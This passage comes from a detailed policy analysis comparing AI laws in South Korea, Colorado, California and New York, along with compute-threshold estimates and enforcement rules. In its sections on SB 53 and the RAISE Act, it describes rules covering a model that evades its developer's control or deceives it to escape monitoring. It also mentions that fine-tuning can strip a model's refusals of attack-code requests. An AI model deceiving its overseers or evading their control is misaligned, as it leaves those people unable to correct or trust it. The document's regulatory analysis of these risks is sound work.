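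South Koreans have firmer rights under data protection law. *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (양, 2025) identifies the relevant provision as Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act, which concerns fully automated decisions. That provision does not help an applicant if a manager had a real part in the decision, and the manager's involvement may also put the applicant outside the high-impact track.

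### A light first year and its critics

The ministry gave companies a grace period of at least a year before fines, and limited investigations during that period to exceptional cases such as deaths or human rights violations. It wanted to reduce confusion and give businesses time to prepare. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* describes this as part of a "minimum regulation" approach. Lee cites a December 2025 survey in which 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups felt unready to comply.

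The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, argued more broadly against slowing AI development. 박 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지*, quotes him as distinguishing a leading country that moderates its pace from one that slows itself down while still catching up. He also wanted AI development to have brakes that work. A grace period makes sense for a start-up that cannot tell whether its product is high-impact. The case for one is much weaker for a developer that can afford to train a model above 10^26 FLOP, particularly one that already has similar duties in the EU.

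According to Lee, civil society groups object that the act protects users too little, with ineffective thresholds and few consequences for companies. South Korea's human rights commission warned that the decree's vagueness would create gaps and loopholes. Human rights lawyers also criticised the lack of protection from impersonation and fraud. Lee gives the example of Grok, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photos into sexually explicit ones. The act would require a label on such a picture but would not otherwise help the person in it. Other Korean laws punish people who make sexual deepfakes to distribute them, but do not require changes to the generator.

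Some industry-minded critics share the complaint about consequences. In *통합적 접근의 명암*, 김 and 오마르 (2025) argue that compute thresholds, labels and high-impact classifications add paperwork without making companies truly accountable. This criticism is fair for the impact assessment but less convincing for the safety track, because a developer that repeats its tests after mitigation learns whether the risk fell.

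### Amendments passed and proposed in 2026

The first substantial amendment of the year mainly promoted the AI industry. The National Assembly passed it on 30 December 2025, and its remaining parts took effect on 21 July 2026. The government approved a matching revision of the enforcement decree a week earlier. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) reports that the revision covers public procurement, support for start-ups and help for "AI-vulnerable" groups. In the May proposal, these groups included job seekers, farmers and women returning to work, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). Job seekers were included because they may be unable to afford good AI services, not because employers may use AI to reject them.

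In October, 이 (2026) reported in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* that another amendment had passed, which requires training data built through government projects to be available on a public platform.

Members of the National Assembly introduced nine more amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One bill would classify AI as high-impact if it significantly influences how employers assign work and manage staff, which would settle one of Kang's questions. Another would require companies to set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do.

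Kim Sung-won and nine colleagues proposed the bill most relevant to catastrophic harm. It would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that existing law has only general rules on high-impact AI and no adequate safety regime for dangerous models. That understates Article 32, but designation would fill a gap, because the government could act on a model that helps with cyberattacks even if its developer trained it with less than 10^26 FLOP.

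The government prefers to rely mainly on the laws already in place. In September it was revising its guidelines to make the high-impact criteria more specific, according to 서울신문's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과* (2026). 서울신문's *AI 입법 중복 막는다…정부, 기본법 중심 정비* (2026) reports that in November the government decided to rely first on the Basic Act and other existing laws, and to propose separate legislation only for gaps such as defence and national security.

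## Colorado, California and New York: discrimination law and catastrophic-risk law

Across Colorado, California and New York, separate statutes address harm to individuals and catastrophic harm. Colorado's two AI laws, of 2024 and 2026, cover decisions about individuals, such as hiring. California's SB 53 (2025) and New York's RAISE Act (2025, amended in 2026) cover disasters involving the most powerful models. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that most state AI laws and proposals focus on bias, discrimination and similar concerns, so the California and New York laws are exceptions.

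### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) had a single regulated tier, high-risk AI systems, which were those that made a "consequential decision" or were a substantial factor in one. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected someone's access to education, work, loans, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or their cost or terms. A system's tier depended on what it did once deployed, whereas under the EU's AI Act it depends on the use the developer intends.

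Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which the act defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact on grounds such as age, race, sex or limited proficiency in English. Most deployers also had to have a risk management program and complete an impact assessment at least once a year.

Under the act, before making a decision, an employer had to tell job applicants that it was using the system. If it rejected an applicant, it had to give the main reasons, explain how much the system had contributed and identify the data behind the result. The applicant had the right to correct wrong data and to appeal, with human review if technically feasible.

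The act excluded chatbots from its high-risk category if their terms of use prohibited discriminatory or harmful content, unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision. This exclusion achieved little, because a chatbot that played no part in such a decision was not high-risk anyway. An employer that pasted CVs into an ordinary chatbot and hired from its ranking would have been deploying a high-risk system. The chatbot's developer faced less legal risk, because its duty of care covered only discrimination arising from "intended and contracted uses". If a patient asked the chatbot about symptoms, the company had to disclose only that the patient was talking to an AI system, and only if this was not obvious.

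As introduced, the bill would have regulated general-purpose models directly. It required their developers to have a copyright policy, summarise the training content and explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that built on it. These duties closely resembled the EU's baseline duties for general-purpose models. Legislators removed them before passing the bill.

### Two years of delay, then a replacement

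The act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026 in a special session in August 2025, through bill SB25B-004 (BABL AI, *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law*, 2024, later updated). Elon Musk's xAI then challenged the act in federal court. The court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler mentions only that the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed he would not enforce the act that summer. Both accounts may be right, and the act never took effect.

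Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about over-regulation and says a bipartisan legislative committee recommended it. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the first "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

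The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. It regulates "automated decision-making technology", which processes personal data to produce output that people use in decisions about an individual. The main changes are these:

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
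|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The system is a substantial factor in a consequential decision | The technology materially influences a consequential decision |
| Discrimination | New duty of reasonable care | No new duty; existing anti-discrimination law applies |
| Internal procedures | Risk management program and yearly impact assessments | Records kept for three years |
| Before the decision | Notice to the person, directly if possible | Notice, which may be a prominent public one |
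| After a refusal | Main reasons, the system's role and the data used | Description of the decision and the system's role within 30 days; details of the data on request |
| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
| Review | Appeal, with human review if technically feasible | Human review and reconsideration, if commercially reasonable |
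| Chatbots | Disclosure that the user is dealing with AI | No general disclosure duty |

Most of the individual rights therefore survive in some form, but the duties meant to prevent discrimination are gone. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) also singles out the loss of the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. An applicant can still find out that an employer used a ranking tool and ask for a person to reconsider the decision. But no one has to check beforehand whether the tool marks down older applicants, and a single rejection letter will rarely reveal such a pattern.

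The right to human review is fairly strong as written. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires the reviewer to be trained, to have the authority to overturn the decision, to look at the available primary evidence and not to simply defer to the system. But the phrase "commercially reasonable" weakens the right, because an employer that receives 20,000 applications for 50 jobs could argue that reviewing every rejection would cost too much.

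Applicants cannot enforce these rights themselves, because only the attorney general can bring a case under the new law. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, which covers less than half of one full-time post. People can still sue under older anti-discrimination law. In those cases, fault is divided between developer and deployer, and the developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to.

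### What the new Colorado law does with general-purpose models

SB 26-189 excludes chatbots more clearly than the 2024 act did. A chatbot that answers questions or generates content falls outside the law if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use prohibit this. A developer can meet most of these conditions by marketing the chatbot carefully and adding a line to its terms.

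The exclusion is harder to apply when an employer ranks applicants with an ordinary chatbot. It requires that the chatbot is not "intended by a person" for such decisions, and the employer is a person who intends that use. On this reading, the employer has all of a deployer's duties and the chatbot's developer has none. The employer could argue that the phrase refers to whoever supplies the chatbot. The attorney general can make rules to clarify the law and could sensibly settle this question.

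The law also excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reader. Language models are often used to write neutral summaries of CVs, and the law does not cover this use if the model gives no score, ranking or recommendation. But a summary that leaves out an applicant's best qualification can lose them the job as surely as a low score, and under this exclusion the employer might not have to disclose that it used AI.

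A company that supplies a model to a recruitment software firm counts as a developer if it designed or marketed the model for recruitment, but not if the firm built the model into its product without the company's actual knowledge. Large suppliers with thousands of business customers will often lack that knowledge. Neither Colorado law requires anyone to assess whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

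### SB 1047 and the veto

California's legislature had tried to address catastrophic harm in 2024 with Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. The bill would have covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 operations to train, as well as versions on which another company had spent $10 million or more (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the attorney general and be able to switch off models under their control. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Companies renting out computing clusters would have had to identify their customers and be able to shut down the training of an advanced model, according to an analysis by the California Assembly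 Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he asked whether the threshold should depend on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks. He warned that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions.

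This is the reasoning behind risk tiers, and this reasoning suits hiring better than it suits help with biological weapons. Newsom's point about smaller models is stronger, and a model trained only on viral genomes is a good example.

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on its recommendations. But SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold and contains no test based on use. Legislators dealt with the point about smaller models only by acknowledging that they may need another law and telling the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year. They did reduce the burden on developers. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, no checks on customers of computing clusters and no liability for the harm itself. It mainly requires large developers to publish their safety practices and follow them.

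Legislators narrowed SB 53 further before passing it. They lightened the duties of developers with less than $500 million in revenue and added an exemption for information that is already public, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, according to another analysis for the California Legislature.

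### Who is covered by SB 53, and what counts as a catastrophe

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer, and it counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers.

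The revenue test protects universities and small companies, but revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. A start-up could raise several billion dollars, train one of the world's most capable models and have almost no revenue. It would have to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but would not be required to have a safety framework.

"Catastrophic risk" has a precise meaning in SB 53. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An attack that killed 30 people, injured nobody else and caused $900 million in damage would not qualify. A fall in share prices does not count as damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

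- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The second item leaves out cyberattacks that a person carries out with a model's advice. Suppose a criminal asks a chatbot how to break into a power company's network, follows the advice and blacks out a region. People die in hospitals, and the damage exceeds $1 billion. This risk would not qualify, because expert help counts only for the listed weapons and a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. It would qualify if the criminal had instead given an AI agent a target and left it to break in alone. The definition is narrower than the concern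 in the legislature's own findings, which mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking". The EU's Code of Practice covers both versions of the attack.

### Frameworks, internal use and incident reports

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what precautions it then takes, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. The developer chooses its own thresholds and precautions, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't follow them. This gives developers a reason to promise little, because modest commitments are harder to break. However, the framework is public, and a developer that makes a material change must publish its reasons within 30 days.

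The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new model, summarising its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer can leave out trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but must normally describe what it removed and why.

SB 53 also covers models that a developer uses only inside the company. The framework must address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must send confidential summaries of its assessments of these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Brazil's bill and the Council of Europe convention largely exclude work done before release, although a developer might use its strongest model for months before selling it.

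Frontier developers of any size must report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Developers must report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, even if no harm results, when the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. All other kinds of incident require actual harm. For example, the theft of a model's weights is reportable only if someone dies or is injured as a result. By then the thief may have had the model for months, and an earlier report might have helped the authorities prevent the injury.

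### Whistleblowers and injured people

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Covered employees may report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act's safety rules, to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people in the company. A large developer must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on its response. Employees can sue if the company retaliates. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

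SB 53 gives no comparable claim to a person injured by a frontier model. Only the attorney general can seek its civil penalties, which do not compensate the injured. Members of the public can report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, and every frontier developer must publish a way for people to contact the company. Injured people keep whatever claims they have under existing law, and a published framework could help them show that a company ignored precautions it had promised. But SB 53 does not help a rejected job applicant or a patient who gets wrong information from a chatbot.

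### How New York's RAISE Act differs

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 in a stricter form than the one that became law. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a complete rewrite, and Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes a near stalemate before legislative leaders won back some of what they had lost. Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended act closely follows SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the amendments adopted California's revenue threshold and postponed enforcement until January 2027.

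The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, and with it the gap for cyberattacks that a human directs. The main differences are:

- **Incident reports.** A developer has 72 hours, which run from the moment it determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe so.
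- **The framework.** It must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. In California, it must describe how the developer "approaches" them.
- **Internal use.** A developer that does not want to report every three months needs the state's agreement to another schedule. In California, it can choose any reasonable schedule and inform the state.
- **The regulator.** A new office in the Department of Financial Services runs the system and will recommend changes to the law.
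- **Registration.** Large developers must file disclosure statements and pay assessments, and the office publishes a list of those that have filed, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).
- **Whistleblowers.** MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act has no whistleblower protections, and that legislators also dropped third-party audits.

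New York will therefore have a more specialised regulator that receives reports sooner, while California gives more help to insiders who think a report is missing or false. Most large developers will have to comply with both laws, so New York's 72-hour deadline may in practice replace California's 15-day one.

### Federal efforts to override the state laws

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Overriding state law with federal law, called pre-emption, normally requires an act of Congress or an agency rule made under one.

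The most detailed proposal in Congress is a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would for three years bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". In return, federal law would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the draft requires twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

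The phrase "targeting the development of AI models" describes SB 53 and the RAISE Act much better than Colorado's law, which mostly regulates how employers, lenders and others use AI in decisions. Whether the phrase covers Colorado's documentation duties for developers might be disputed. For catastrophic risk, the draft could be a fair exchange if the federal audits were rigorous, since neither California nor New York requires any audit. Under SB 53, if a federal incident-reporting rule is at least as strict as California's, the state can let developers comply with that rule instead.

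Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by late October, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that the privacy group EPIC had contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since December 2025. With no federal law and the dispute continuing, the state laws stand for now.

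### One developer in January 2027

Of these state laws, only SB 53 was in force in early December 2026. All three states' laws should first apply together in January 2027. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue releases a model that month that was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. It offers the model as a chatbot and sells employers a tool that uses the model to rank job applicants.

| | Colorado (SB 26-189) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
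|---|---|---|---|
| Why the company has duties | It sells a tool for hiring decisions | Training compute, with heavier duties because of its revenue | Same as California |
| At release | Tell employers the tool's intended uses, training data, limits and how to review its results | Publish a safety framework and a report on catastrophic risks | Same, with a more detailed framework; also file a disclosure statement |
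| Use of the model inside the company | No duty | Send confidential risk summaries to the state | Same |
| The model deceives the company to escape monitoring, raising catastrophic risk | No duty | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| The tool marks down applicants over 50 | Possible liability under existing discrimination law | No duty under SB 53 | No duty under the RAISE Act |
| The chatbot gives a patient a wrong answer | No duty | No duty under SB 53 | No duty under the RAISE Act |

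If the company stops selling the ranking tool and bans such uses of its chatbot, it should have no duties in Colorado, but its duties in California and New York stay the same. A small software firm that sells the same tool built on a much weaker model has duties in Colorado but none under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. In Colorado, an employer that buys the tool has to notify applicants and offer them a review, whatever model the tool contains.

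## Which models each law covers: a worked comparison

Laws in the EU, South Korea, California and New York use training compute as a trigger, while the other laws do not. Comparing the laws therefore starts with an estimate of the compute used to train a model.

### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate for a language model is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only those parameters.

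The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept this formula. They also let developers estimate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. Either way, the estimate may be off by up to 30%. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used 1.17 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

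The formula covers training on a fixed set of text. It leaves out generating training data and much of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and the developer adjusts it to favour the better ones. Both can matter near a threshold. By the formula, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose the developer selected some of those tokens from 10 trillion that a model of the same size had generated. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25.

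The European Commission expects developers to count the compute used to generate data, including data they discard, unless the data is publicly accessible. They don't have to count safety tests, failed experiments or the training of a separate model that scores answers. California's total also includes reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

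### Three models under every law

Consider three invented language models:

- **Small:** 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, or 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.
- **Medium:** 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, or 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.
- **Large:** 1 trillion parameters and 30 trillion tokens, or 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

Assume each developer trained its model on web pages containing personal data, had more than $500 million in revenue last year, and releases the model in January 2027 as a public chatbot. The chatbot's marketing and terms of use rule out using it to make decisions about people. The table treats laws that are not in force as if they were.

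| Law | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Duties over personal data | Same | Same |
| Council of Europe convention (not in force) | Whatever duties each state imposes to protect human rights | Same | Same |
| EU AI Act | Baseline model duties; tell users that they are dealing with AI | Also the systemic-risk duties | Same as medium |
| Brazil, Bill 2338 (pending) | Preliminary assessment; further duties if it finds systemic risk | Same | Same |
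| Canada, AIDA (lapsed) | Assess and mitigate risks; third-party assessment | Same | Same |
| Canada, Bill C-36 (pending) | Duties over personal data | Same | Same |
| Canada, Bill C-34 (pending) | Chatbot safety duties, if it has enough users | Same | Same |
| South Korea | Notice and labels | Same | Also safety duties, if it is state of the art and likely to affect rights widely |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | None | None | None |
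| California, SB 53 | None | None | Safety framework, risk reports, incident reports |
| New York, RAISE Act | None | None | Much the same as California |

The small model passes the EU's indicative test for general-purpose models. The European Commission's examples exclude narrower models, such as one for transcribing speech and one for modelling the weather, even when trained with 10^24 FLOP.

Only the EU imposes safety duties on the medium model because of its size, and the developer could try to avoid these duties by arguing that the model is not among the most advanced. This argument looks fairly strong, since EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, more than fifty times the medium model's total. The European Commission will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold, along with evidence such as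 benchmark scores, but it will not accept a claim that the developer's safeguards have removed the risk.

Extra duties apply to the large model in four of the places in the table. Illinois could be a fifth, since AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that the state has also enacted a frontier AI law.

### The medium model in three uses

Suppose the medium model's developer drops the chatbot and sells other companies access to the model through a programming interface (API). The EU's rules for the model would stay the same, because offering it through an API counts as putting it on the market. In Brazil, the developer would also have to help its customers reduce risks. Canada's chatbot bill would probably no longer apply to the developer, and South Korea's notice and labelling duties would fall on the companies that offer services to users. California and New York would still require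 nothing of the developer.

Now a bank builds a credit-scoring tool on the API. Most of the new duties fall on the bank:

- Under the GDPR, it needs a valid exception before it can refuse loans by a solely automated decision.
- Under the EU AI Act, it has high-risk duties from December 2027 and must assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights.
- In South Korea, the tool is high-impact unless bank staff seriously review its scores.
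- In Colorado, it has a deployer's duties, such as notice and human review.
- In Brazil, refused applicants would have a right to an explanation only if regulators treat credit as an essential service.

The bank's duties would stay the same if it switched from the large model to the small one. The only difference would be that the small model's developer does not have to assess systemic risks.

In the third case, the developer never sells the model and only its own staff use it. The European Commission still considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it internally in ways that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Using the model to rank the company's job applicants would qualify, so the systemic-risk duties would apply in full. Using it only for research experiments probably would not qualify.

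California and New York also regulate internal use, but only above 10^26 FLOP. South Korea's safety duties may not apply to internal models, whatever their size, because Eichen describes a developer under the Korean act as an entity that "develops and provides" AI. The GDPR applies to training on personal data whether or not the developer releases the model.

Size therefore decides coverage in California and New York, and is the main factor in the EU's systemic-risk rules and South Korea's safety track. Use decides coverage in Colorado and in the upper tiers of the EU, Brazilian and South Korean rules. The remaining rules have other criteria. The GDPR and Bill C-36 depend on personal data, Brazil's general-purpose duties on the range of tasks a system can perform, and Bill C-34 on what a chatbot can do and how many people use it.

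### When a company that modifies a model becomes its developer

The European Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as the developer of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

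Suppose a recruitment software company fine-tunes the medium model on 20 billion tokens of CVs and job advertisements. This takes 6 × 200 billion × 20 billion, or 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP. A third of the compute used to train the original model is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 250 times as much. The company would have to train the model on more than 5 trillion tokens to exceed that threshold.

If the company does not know and cannot estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is lower than the true figure for the medium model, so a developer that keeps its compute secret can bring its customers under the rules sooner.

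A company whose modification meets the test has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this level.

The rule works well for the recruitment company, which has no realistic way to assess whether the model could help someone attack a power grid, but badly for a company that trains a published model to stop refusing requests for attack code. Removing those refusals could greatly increase the risk, yet fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The European Commission could still act, because the one-third figure is only indicative, but its FAQ presents that figure as the deciding test.

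South Korea's guidelines handle this case better. According to Eichen, fine-tuning that changes the risk profile of a high-performance system can transfer the safety duties, however little compute it uses. But a company may find it hard to tell in advance whether its own changes qualify.

### How many models pass the thresholds

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that may have. Only two have estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26). The list includes no models released after about mid-2025, so these counts are minimums.

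Only forecasts are available for late 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected 24 by the end of 2026, with a 90% interval of 12 to 38. Its growth rates imply about 77 models above 10^25 by the same date. If these forecasts are about right, the EU's threshold now covers roughly three times as many models as California's.

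Officials do not always agree with such estimates. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the South Korean government believed no existing model met its criteria for high-performance AI. Yet Epoch AI's compute estimate for Grok-3, released in February 2025, is more than four times the Korean threshold. The government may have thought Grok-3 failed one of the other two conditions, but a few months earlier it had said that no model met the compute condition.

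Training compute is hard to check from outside. When developers publish too little, Epoch AI often infers it from benchmark scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In one check, it put the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. That estimate would have wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. When the California Department of Technology reviews the state's definitions each year, it must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

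### The case against compute thresholds

Critics say that compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, partly because developers need less of it each year to reach a given level of performance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its main training stage than its predecessor, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times more than the one before it.

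Another reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. Suppose 1 trillion of the small model's training tokens came from the large model. Generating them took 2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the small model's total rises to about 2.7 × 10^24. That is still well below the EU's threshold, because the European Commission does not count the 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP used to train the large model.

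The third reason is run-time compute, which a model uses after training. A model may solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once may take only 10^24 in a model that does more work on each question. Ansari finds that the threshold rules he compares, including the EU's, do not count run-time compute.

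*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes adding the logarithms of training compute and run-time compute, each with its own weight. The sum might track capability better, but it would make a poor legal trigger. Run-time compute depends on the customer and can change with every question, so a developer could not know before release which duties it had.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has the opposite complaint. According to EconoTimes, he argues that a proposed American threshold of 10^25 FLOP would impose costs on smaller developers that richer laboratories could easily absorb. Legislators could meet this objection by raising the threshold, but the law would then not cover as many of the efficient and distilled models that worry the other critics.

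### A first filter

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that compute is an imperfect measure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats it as a proxy that can prompt an audit or risk assessment before training begins. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that tests of dangerous capabilities can miss failures nobody has thought of, while compute is objective and measurable. Ansari considers thresholds useful for finding models that deserve a closer look, but not enough by themselves.

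This kind of filter needs regular revision. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), LawAI's comments on the report of that name, warns that numerical thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete, but points out that governments face the same problem in other fields and regulate anyway. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new act of Parliament, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.

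The defence is convincing for the EU, where the threshold only creates a presumption. It is much weaker for California and New York, where the threshold determines whether the law applies. If the distilled small model were very good at breaking into networks, the European Commission could designate it, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not apply to it.

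## Who can enforce each law, and with what penalty

A company can ignore a law if nobody can bring a case, or if the penalty is smaller than the cost of complying. Enforcement depends on who may start a case, what they must show, what a court or regulator can order, and how much the company pays. Brazil's bill would let affected people sue, while the AI laws of the EU, South Korea and the three US states leave most enforcement to officials.

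### Who can start a case

Article 11 of the National Congress text would let people in Brazil defend their rights under the bill before the regulator or in court, individually or collectively. If an employer refused to explain a job applicant's ranking, the applicant could sue without waiting for the regulator to act. Brazilian law already lets public prosecutors, public defenders and established associations sue on behalf of a group or the public at large. If a recruitment tool slightly lowered the scores of everyone who spoke a certain dialect, an association could sue for all of them, even if no single applicant had lost enough to justify hiring a lawyer.

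Under Article 85 of the EU's AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account. The article does not give the person a right to a decision, and the Act contains no right to compensation. The GDPR provides both rights, and people can take a data protection authority to court if it does not handle their complaint.

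The AI Act does allow one form of collective enforcement. It amends the EU's directive on representative actions so that approved consumer organisations can enforce the Act, for example by asking a court to stop a chatbot company from breaking it. This is less useful for job applicants, who are not usually consumers in their dealings with an employer.

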